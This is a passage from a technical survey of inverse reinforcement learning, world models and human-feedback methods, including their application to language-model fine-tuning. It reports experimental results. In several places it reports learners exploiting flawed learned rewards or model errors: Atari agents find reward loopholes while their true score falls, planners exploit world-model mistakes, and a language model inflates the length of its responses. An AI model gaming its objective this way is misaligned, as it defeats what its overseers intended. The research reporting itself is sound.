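$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that two distributions place differently. The first term measures the error of the learned transition function $\hat\tau$ where the policy goes in the model. The second is the difference between the policy's occupancy measure in the model, $\hat\eta^\pi$, and the expert's recorded one, $\tilde\eta_E$. The third is the difference between the expert's recordings and her true long-run behaviour, $\eta_E$. With occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1 and rewards scaled to lie between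 −1 and 1, the largest possible gap in return is 2.

Suppose the model misplaces 1% of the probability over next states, on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 18, so this error adds 0.18 to the bound. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 198 and the error adds 1.98, which makes the bound almost uninformative because no gap can exceed 2. Errors build up because a wrong prediction puts the simulated agent in the wrong state, and every later prediction starts from there. A model that is accurate for one step can therefore be unreliable over a long task, although the actual loss may be far smaller than the bound.

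Yue and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. The next table shows the returns when the data consisted of 5,000 steps by an expert program and 5,000 steps of random behaviour. The "plain combination" runs maximum-entropy IRL in a learned world model and uses an existing offline method as the planner.

| Robot | Expert | CLARE | Best of four other methods | Plain combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
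| Walker2d | 5,010 | 2,874 | 257 | −525 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 1,892 | 524 | 1 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 1,960 | 1,000 | 114 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 1,114 | 124 | −11 |

The plain combination failed on every robot, so a world model alone was not enough. CLARE usually did much better than the other methods but still fell well short of the expert. With 10,000 expert steps and no random ones, it nearly matched the expert on Walker2d, with a return of 4,991, but earned less than half the expert's return on Half-Cheetah. On Hopper it earned 2,605, less than the 2,854 earned by IQ-Learn, which uses no world model.

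### Putting the caution in the planner

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, keep the caution in a separate term. They look for the reward $r_\theta$ under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + U(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

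$U$ is a penalty that increases with the world model's uncertainty. In principle, this leaves $r_\theta$ free to describe the expert's preferences. However, the policy depends only on the sum of $r_\theta$ and $U$, so a flexible enough reward could cancel the penalty. If an expert often visits a place where the model is uncertain, we can't tell from the demonstrations alone how much of the reward there reflects her preferences and how much offsets the penalty.

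Zeng and colleagues prove that the world model needs to be accurate only in the states and actions that the expert visits. This greatly reduces the data needed, since nobody has to record every possible accident. Given enough data on those states and actions, their method finds a reward that explains her recorded actions almost as well as any reward could. But this guarantee doesn't cover the reward's value in places she never goes, such as the side room in the earlier example.

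The method usually did far better than CLARE in tests on the same kinds of simulated robot. With mixed data that included expert-level behaviour, it scored 11,231 on Half-Cheetah, close to the expert's 12,175, while CLARE scored 623. On Hopper with medium-quality data, it scored 2,453, below both CLARE (3,015) and behavioural cloning (2,801).

Yue and colleagues reported a score of about 4,900 for CLARE on Half-Cheetah with equal amounts of expert and medium data. Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's poor results in their own tests to the small share of expert data. CLARE fits the combined behaviour in all the recordings, so it ends up imitating the mediocre ones. With the weights in the earlier example, for instance, if the model's predictions are uncertain for 60% of the expert's pairs and there are 100 times as many other pairs, nearly 60% of the total weight can move to behaviour that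 wasn't the expert's.

Zeng and colleagues also took a reward learned from one set of recordings, used it to label another set, and trained a policy on those labels. The policy did about as well as one trained by running IRL directly on the second set. This is better evidence that the reward is accurate than a good imitation score, but both sets involved the same robot, task and physics.

### Imitation inside the model

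If the aim is only to imitate, the learner can use a world model without inferring the expert's goals. DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023), in *DITTO*, train a world model on recordings of Atari games. The model compresses what has happened so far into a *latent state*, a list of numbers from which it can redraw the current frame and predict what comes next. The learner starts from one of the expert's latent states and plays 15 steps inside the model. At each step, it receives the reward

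$$r_t = \frac{z_t^E \cdot z_t^\pi}{\max\big(\lVert z_t^E \rVert, \lVert z_t^\pi \rVert\big)^2},$$

where $z_t^E$ is the expert's latent state at that step and $z_t^\pi$ is the learner's. If both are $(3, 4)$, the reward is 1. If the learner's is $(4, 3)$, the reward is $24/25 = 0.96$, and if it is $(6, 8)$, the reward is $50/100 = 0.5$.

DITTO addresses a weakness of behavioural cloning. When a cloned driving policy drifts slightly towards the kerb, it encounters a view missing from the demonstrations, makes a worse decision, and drifts further. DITTO's learner makes such mistakes inside the learned world model and earns more reward by returning to the expert's path.

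The method matched or exceeded the expert program's average score in all five games tested, without playing the real game during training. World models trained on recordings of a much weaker player worked about as well as those trained on the expert's own games. DeMoss and colleagues suggest this is because both players had encountered a similar range of situations. The variety of the recordings seems to matter more than the player's skill for training a world model.

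A version of GAIL trained inside the same world model was also more stable than earlier attempts to run GAIL on Atari images, although it collapsed twice on *Ms Pacman*. The latent states seem to make learning from images easier. But DITTO rewards only similarity to the expert, so it doesn't encourage the learner to correct the expert's mistakes.

### When a tiny error in the model ruins the reward

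Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong at all, none of the three standard behavioural models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. For comparison, a constant reward is at a STARC distance of 0.5 from any reward under which some policies score higher than others.

The drawbridge from an earlier section shows why. A driver takes a detour with a penalty of 3 to avoid a bridge with an expected penalty of 5. The bridge is up exactly half the time, but the world model puts this at 51%. Consider a reward of −495 for choosing the bridge when it is up and 505 when it is down. According to the model, the bridge is worth

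$$0.51 \times (-495) + 0.49 \times 505 = -5,$$

so this reward explains the detour perfectly. With the true probabilities, the bridge is worth $0.5 \times (-495) + 0.5 \times 505 = 5$, and a planner would choose it. An even smaller error in the model could do the same with larger rewards. Rewards that ignore the outcome of an action rule out this example, but potential shaping can cause a similar error.

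Like the theorem about discount factors, this is a worst case that depends on implausible rewards. Skalse and Abate point to an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that aims to reduce the effect of wrong dynamics.

A planner can behave well with a badly wrong reward because the method chooses a reward that reproduces the demonstrations *under the assumed model*. If the planner uses that same model, the errors in the reward and the model cancel. For example, a planner whose model has the bridge up 51% of the time still takes the detour, as the driver did. This helps explain how offline methods can imitate well with imperfect models.

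Because of this cancellation, a more accurate model can make the planner's behaviour worse. If an engineer later corrects the 51% to 50% but keeps the old reward, the planner starts taking the bridge. The researcher needs to infer the reward again whenever the model changes. Even with a perfect model of the world, the method could infer the wrong reward if the driver overestimates how often the bridge is up.

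### Learning on real robots

A learner that can act in the real world can correct its model as it goes. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, February 2026) used this approach to teach robot arms to handle objects in under 40 minutes per task. People operated the arms to record 10 to 15 demonstrations of each task. The learner saw the camera images and joint positions, but not the operators' commands. It also had no hand-written reward, simulator or pretrained network.

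The method, called MPAIL2, repeats these steps:

1. An encoder compresses the current images and joint readings into a latent state of 512 numbers.
2. A planner samples 512 plans of seven actions each, and the world model predicts the latent states that each plan would lead to.
3. The planner adds up the learned rewards along each plan, plus an estimate of the return after the seventh step. It refines the best plans over five rounds, and the robot carries out the first action of the result.
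4. Between episodes, the program updates the encoder, world model, reward, value estimate and policy using everything the robot has experienced so far.

The learned reward, $r(z, z')$, is a function of two successive latent states. Training raises it for pairs from the demonstrations and lowers it for pairs from the robot's attempts, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too sharply between the two groups. This is adversarial training, so the reward keeps changing while the robot learns from it.

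Han and colleagues saved a copy of the system every ten episodes. They report success rates for the final copy and for the best one, which they picked afterwards by testing the copies. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Task | Best copy | Final copy | Best copy without the planner | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a line | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
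| Pick up a block and place it | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |
| Push a block, seen by one fixed camera | 63% | 59% | 29% | 26% |

Behavioural cloning had the advantage of seeing the demonstrators' commands. In the pick-and-place task, the cloned policy often missed the block and continued the movement with an empty gripper. After about ten minutes of practice, MPAIL2 learned to go back and try again, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

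The best copies make the method look more reliable than it is. The final copy did far better than cloning at pick-and-place, about the same at the mug task, and much worse at pushing the block. Picking the best copy requires recognising success without using the learned reward, which is easy when the goal is to move a block past a line. Han and colleagues say there is still no practical rule for when to stop training.

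Han and colleagues also compared MPAIL2 with a reinforcement-learning method that received rewards as well as people's commands. The reinforcement-learning method never succeeded at any of the real tasks. They attribute this to the small amount of practice, and note that earlier successes with this method relied almost entirely on pretrained image networks.

### Which parts of the system helped?

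On a real robot, the method never succeeded without a world model, and it succeeded sometimes with a world model but no planner. In a simulated block-pushing task, the planner helped most while the reward was changing quickly. After 200 rounds of training, the planner succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 36% for the policy acting alone. After 500 rounds, the planner's success rate had fallen to 34%, while the policy's had risen to 63% because it had learned from the planner's experience.

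The world model also had to learn independently of the reward. Han and colleagues trained the encoder on the reward and value estimates as well as on predicting the next latent state. In four of five runs, the encoder mapped the demonstrations to nearly a single point in the latent space for part of the training. The reward could then no longer separate demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

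The robot reused what it had learned about objects in new tasks. After learning to pick and place in one direction, it learned the opposite direction from new demonstrations, and its best copy succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 53% from scratch. Transferring only the encoder and world model worked about as well as transferring everything. This supports reusing world models, but it doesn't test whether a learned reward still works in a new situation, because the robot learned a new reward from the new demonstrations.

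The world model's predictions were good only for a very short time. In episodes of real block-pushing that it hadn't trained on, its error in predicting the learned reward one step ahead was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode. The error rose to 43% at seven steps ahead, which is less than a second at about ten steps a second. The robot replans after every action, which limits the damage from errors late in a plan. The predictions also depended only modestly on the robot's action. Replacing that action with another that the planner might have chosen raised the one-step error by about 9%.

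Han and colleagues also found that the learned reward correlated strongly with how close the block ended up to the goal. But untrained reward networks showed correlations of similar strength, positive or negative at random, because almost any function of the images changes with the block's position. Training made the correlation positive, as it should be, but its strength is little evidence that the robot had learned the goal.

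A simulation experiment compared a reward based on outcomes with one based on actions. Late in training, the outcome reward still ranked the robot's episodes somewhat better than chance. Its rank correlation with the true return was 0.27, while the action reward's was zero. Once the robot moves like the demonstrator, its movements no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but the position of the block still does. However, both rewards led to about the same number of successes.

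### Repairing the model with human judgement

A robot can correct its world model through practice only where it can practise safely. In July 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues proposed using human judgments as another source of corrections. A person could compare two sequences generated by the model and say which is more realistic. People can do this even for tasks they couldn't perform themselves, because errors such as an object passing through a wall are easy to see.

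The method, RENEW, uses T-REX's formula for a judge's choice between two recordings, but replaces the total reward with the log-probability that the world model $\hat\tau$ gives to a sequence $\sigma$:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat\tau(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose an agent in a maze walks into a wall, and the model gives a 60% chance that it passes through and a 20% chance that it stays put. The formula then gives a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 25\%$ that a judge will find staying put more realistic. When the judge chooses staying put, training raises the probability the model assigns to the wall stopping the agent.

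The question put to the judge affects the learned reward. If the world model imagines one route that reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall, and another that takes seven steps to go around it, a judge asked which route is *better* may choose the first. A reward trained on that answer would encourage the agent to exploit the model's error about the wall.

Comparisons carry little information, so learning a model from them alone is very inefficient. In small puzzle games, training on around a million comparisons was needed to reach an error comparable to training on 1,000 observed transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. RENEW trains three models and collects comparisons mostly in situations where they disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number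 from random places raised it to 93.2%. RENEW's comparisons also improved the model in the puzzle game *Sokoban*, where random ones made it worse.

If the remaining errors were spread evenly, a 20-step plan would avoid them all about 57% of the time at 97.2% accuracy, and 7% of the time at 87.6%. But a planner that exploits the model will favor plans that rely on those errors. RENEW's way of choosing questions could also miss errors that all three models share. The experiments measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but didn't test whether a policy trained in the repaired model exploits it less.

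The comparisons also came from a program that knew the true outcome, not from human judges. A person would notice an agent walking through a wall but might not notice that a drawbridge is up 51% of the time in the model and 50% in reality. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that errors too small to notice can still affect the inferred reward. It also suggests that anyone who combines RENEW with IRL should repair the model before inferring the reward, because a reward fitted to the broken model may depend on the errors that the repair removes.

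## What other evidence about human preferences can be added to demonstrations?

If a demonstrator never enters a side room, recordings can't show how much she values it, but asking her a single question might reveal this. People can also compare two recordings, correct a robot as it moves, or judge simulated behaviour. Each method provides information that demonstrations lack but introduces its own errors.

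### Comparisons during training

T-REX takes its ranking before training starts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected comparisons while the learner was practising, and used no demonstrations. Three processes run side by side:

1. The learner practises, trying to maximise the current estimate of the reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
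3. A program refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, using the same formula as T-REX.

A person comparing short clips of behaviour only has to recognise which is better, so she can teach things that she couldn't demonstrate. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. In eight standard robot tasks, learning from 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. In Atari games, about 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. With human judges, the learner never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

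Collecting comparisons during training also helps with covariate shift, because people judge the learner's current behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, their *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Brown and colleagues object that the method needs thousands of labels and constant supervision while the policy learns.

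The formula assumes that a judge almost never gets an easy comparison wrong, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. Suppose one clip is better by 10 units of reward and the judge picks the other. Without the adjustment, the loss for this answer is about 10, and training may distort the reward to fit it. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3. The adjustment reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it doesn't correct for judges who consistently prefer the wrong thing.

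### Demonstrations and comparisons together

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combines demonstrations with human comparisons between pairs of clips. Comparisons alone provide little information, since each carries at most one bit and people in these experiments made about 750 an hour. They are also useless if the learner never does anything worth comparing. The learner therefore first imitates an expert game tester, then improves using up to 6,800 comparisons. In one version, the program also generates extra comparisons automatically, always ranking a clip from a demonstration above one from the learner's early attempts.

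The next table shows approximate average scores for six of the nine games. In these experiments, a program judged the clips by comparing their true scores.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
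| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations made the most difference in games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone led to no progress, while comparisons and demonstrations together scored about 3,000 and 52,000, still below the demonstrator's 33,220 and 72,415. In *Enduro*, the demonstrator played poorly, and imitating him held the learner back. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

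Ibarz and colleagues then replaced the program with human judges, who mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. Random errors at this rate did little harm in most games, but the judges' own ideas about good play did more harm. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and collect an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the learner became passive. It's debatable whether this last case is an error, since a person might want to avoid dying even though it doesn't lower the score.

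The final rewards were also less reliable than they appeared from the scores. When the researchers froze a successful reward and trained a new player on it, the player found loopholes in the reward for *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score fell sharply. During the original training, judges could mark down such behaviour as soon as it appeared.

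Comparisons also give little information about how much better one option is than another. A judge who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 points to 10, so the learning algorithm can infer the difference only from other comparisons that happen to include scores in between.

### Corrections

A person can correct a robot during a task, for example by pushing its arm away when it carries coffee too close to her laptop. She doesn't have to demonstrate the whole task, and the correction addresses a mistake the robot is making. But a correction compares only two ways of continuing from the same situation. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between arbitrary trajectories leave less ambiguity about the reward than either corrections or demonstrations, because they can also rank trajectories with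 different starting points. The proof covers what each kind of feedback could reveal in principle and doesn't account for how many comparisons a person would have the patience to make.

The main danger is that the robot may be unable to represent the reason for the push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it further from her body. If the robot's possible rewards include the arm's distance from the table but not from people, the robot may conclude that she wants the arm nearer the table. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), estimates a separate $\beta$ for each correction. If none of the rewards the robot can represent explains a push well, the estimate is low and the robot learns little from the push, which prevents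 a wrong inference but doesn't supply the missing feature.

Two newer methods try to get more information from the person giving demonstrations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can move both the robot and objects in the scene. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that barely varied in the demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that target them.

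### Questions about imagined behaviour

Comparisons and corrections both require the robot to do something first, which is a bad way to find out that a person dislikes car crashes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask about behaviour that a world model has made up. Their method, ReQueST, generates four kinds of trajectory:

- ones on which an ensemble of learned rewards disagrees
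- ones with the highest predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward overrates
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to check what it treats as dangerous
- ones unlike anything the person has judged so far

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. To keep the trajectories believable, the program maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how well trajectory $\tau$ serves one of the four purposes and $p$ is its probability under the world model. A low $\lambda$ allows strange but informative questions, and a high one keeps them realistic.

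In a simple navigation task, the learner practised near the goal and then had to start from a corner near a trap. Methods that used feedback only on real practice never learned about the trap, and 75% of their attempts failed. ReQueST could request feedback on any position, so its reward identified every unsafe state and the final agent never entered the trap. In a car-racing game, requesting feedback on realistic images worked best, and Reddy and colleagues point out that people find unrealistic ones hard to judge. However, the users in their experiments were programs that knew the true reward.

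*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world where the agent collected objects. Training the world model took 160 hours of careful human exploration, but training the reward took only 10 hours of feedback. During training, the agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

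The method inherits the world model's errors. If the model's training data includes no ice, it won't generate a skid for anyone to judge. People may also judge an imagined event differently from a real one. For example, a person who says she would enjoy the side room might leave after a minute.

### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula can describe all of these sources, and several others. Each piece of feedback counts as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. A *grounding function* $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory, and the person chooses according to

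$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

For a comparison, the options are the two clips. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories she could have shown, and for a correction, all the pushes she could have given. The formula also covers actions that nobody meant as feedback. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen between stopping it and letting it continue. Suppose stopping is worth 0 and $\beta = 1$. She would switch the robot off 95% of the time if its plan were worth −3 and 27% of the time if the plan were worth 1, so seeing her do it multiplies the odds that the plan is the bad one rather than the good one by about 3.5. An untrodden carpet can also be evidence, since people who didn't mind walking on it would have left marks.

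Jeon and colleagues combine sources by multiplying the probabilities, giving each kind of feedback its own $\beta$. The program can then calculate which kind of question would be most informative. In their tests, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

This is the Boltzmann model again, so it has the same weakness. Suppose the driver with the outdated map of the traffic lights chooses between two turns whose rewards differ by 1, and we don't know which is higher. She takes the worse turn on seven mornings out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, her choices favour the wrong conclusion, that this turn is better, by about 55 to 1. Someone then asks her ten times which turn is better, and she names the worse one nine times. Multiplying the probabilities raises the odds to about 163,000 to 1. The calculation treats her answers as independent evidence,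 but they come from the same outdated map, and a second source corrects the first only if its errors are different.

The formula also requires the researcher to know which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about the options usually did no harm, but occasionally they made the person's feedback look like the worst possible choice under the true reward, and the robot moved towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

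Estimating $\beta$ from data helps to some extent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* estimates it by first asking people to give feedback for a few rewards that the researcher already knows. The fitted values led to better inferences than a default of 1, even when people had systematic biases. Setting $\beta$ too high harmed inference much more than setting it too low. If someone picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than another's, her choice has a probability of at most 37% under the true reward when $\beta = 1$, but at most 0.7% when $\beta = 5$. The best type of feedback to request also depends on $\beta$. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations for people who make many mistakes, so it isn't always right to start with demonstrations.

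However, with any positive $\beta$, the program would not infer that the driver prefers the turn she usually avoids. The formula extends the Boltzmann model's normative assumption to everything a person does.

### Language models as imitators

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. Developers usually start with a model trained on a huge amount of text and then use *supervised fine-tuning*, a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to predict each next token of example responses. If people wrote the examples, the model learns their mistakes along with their knowledge.

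A language model trained to imitate demonstrations gets no practice at recovering from its own errors, like the cloned driving policy that drifts towards the kerb. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points to a known bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling a response's length can quadruple the bound.

Preference training then adds a reward learned from people's or other models' comparisons of responses. As with backflips, comparisons help because judges may recognise better answers than they could write. But the learned reward also reflects the judges' biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

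IRL could instead extract a reward from the example responses. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), supervised fine-tuning already does this implicitly, since it amounts to learning a reward for every token. But a reward that only favors the writer's habits, like one that only favors the driver's usual turns, can't be used to improve on them.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches directly. Their main method minimises

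$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and it is the only term left when $\lambda$ is zero. The second term links each token's probability to the value $v$ of the text before and after it, so training accounts for the text that a token leads to. The expression in the large brackets is the implied reward.

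With models of up to 3 billion parameters, this method slightly improved summarising, translation and school maths, and made responses noticeably more varied at a similar quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this variety could help later preference training, which needs different responses to compare, but they didn't test this. Training the model on its own text added variety but little accuracy. They think this is because a model can't delete a bad token once it has written it.

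They also checked whether the extracted rewards measured quality. The rank correlation between reward and a standard score was about 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths, while the correlations for rewards implied by ordinary fine-tuning were close to zero. The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, so a high correlation may show only that the reward favours responses resembling the examples. The maths score measures whether the answer is right, and the reward correlated only weakly with it.

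### What newer work gained

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, report larger gains with a much simpler reward. They describe each response by eight numbers: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, its length, and the topics it covers. As in GAIL, the reward comes from a classifier that learns to distinguish the examples from the learner's output. The table shows how often a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, excluding ties.

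| Training with 4,000 examples | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| IRL only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising the two ratings directly | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then IRL | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then IRL with a frozen reward | 58.1% |

IRL worked better when it was added to imitation than when it replaced it. Maximising the ratings directly made the model worse than fine-tuning alone, so the model also learned something from the examples that it didn't learn from the ratings. But the frozen reward had the familiar flaw of favouring long responses. The average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the examples. By the end, the classifier rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's. Updating the classifier during training kept the length near 648 tokens.

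Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rather than people, wrote the examples. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the judge may reward style. An AI also rated the features. The gain over fine-tuning is good evidence that the examples held more information than imitation extracted, but it shows little about inferring people's preferences from flawed writing. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment used flawed demonstrators, but they were simulated.

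A classifier can also identify the expert by irrelevant habits, as the one in the block-lifting task did. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) tried to avoid this by comparing a fine-tuned model's responses with those of the same model before fine-tuning, so that both sets of responses had a similar origin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys the wider field.

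Other recent methods apply IRL to reasoning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward for the steps of an expert's written reasoning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses only reference answers. It trains a judge alongside the model and rewards the model when the judge mistakes the model's answer for the reference.

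### Are preferences a reward function at all?

All of these methods assume that there is a reward function to find, an assumption that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They call the usual view "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises this as the view that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

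One objection is that people's values may have no common scale. Someone choosing between visiting her sick mother and keeping a promise to a friend may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, so her choice doesn't reveal one. Her preferences might not even form a consistent order. Suppose she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. The reward that best fits these choices gives all three the same value and predicts 50% for every pair, which misses the regular pattern in her choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* adds that current training methods treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

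One defense of reward functions is that they only have to be useful approximations. Google Maps can use a table of road penalties to suggest better routes even if drivers have no such table in their heads. The results with a fitted $\beta$ support this defense, since a model that was wrong about people's biases still improved the inferences. Many apparent inconsistencies also disappear once the state includes more context. If a driver prefers the fast road on weekdays and the scenic one on Sundays, the reward can depend on the day.

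This last move has a limit, because with enough context a reward can fit any behaviour, just as the greedy explanation does by giving a reward of 1 to everything a person does. The approximation is useful only if a few stable quantities predict choices in situations that the data didn't cover. That's plausible when the quantities are travel time and tolls, but much less plausible when the question is how someone should treat her mother.

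The reply also does not answer the part of the objection that concerns what AI systems ought to do. Even if a reward function predicted every choice a person made, it would not follow that an AI system ought to maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their role, such as that of an assistant, which the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Behaviour could inform such a negotiation, but IRL has no step in which anyone can object to the result.
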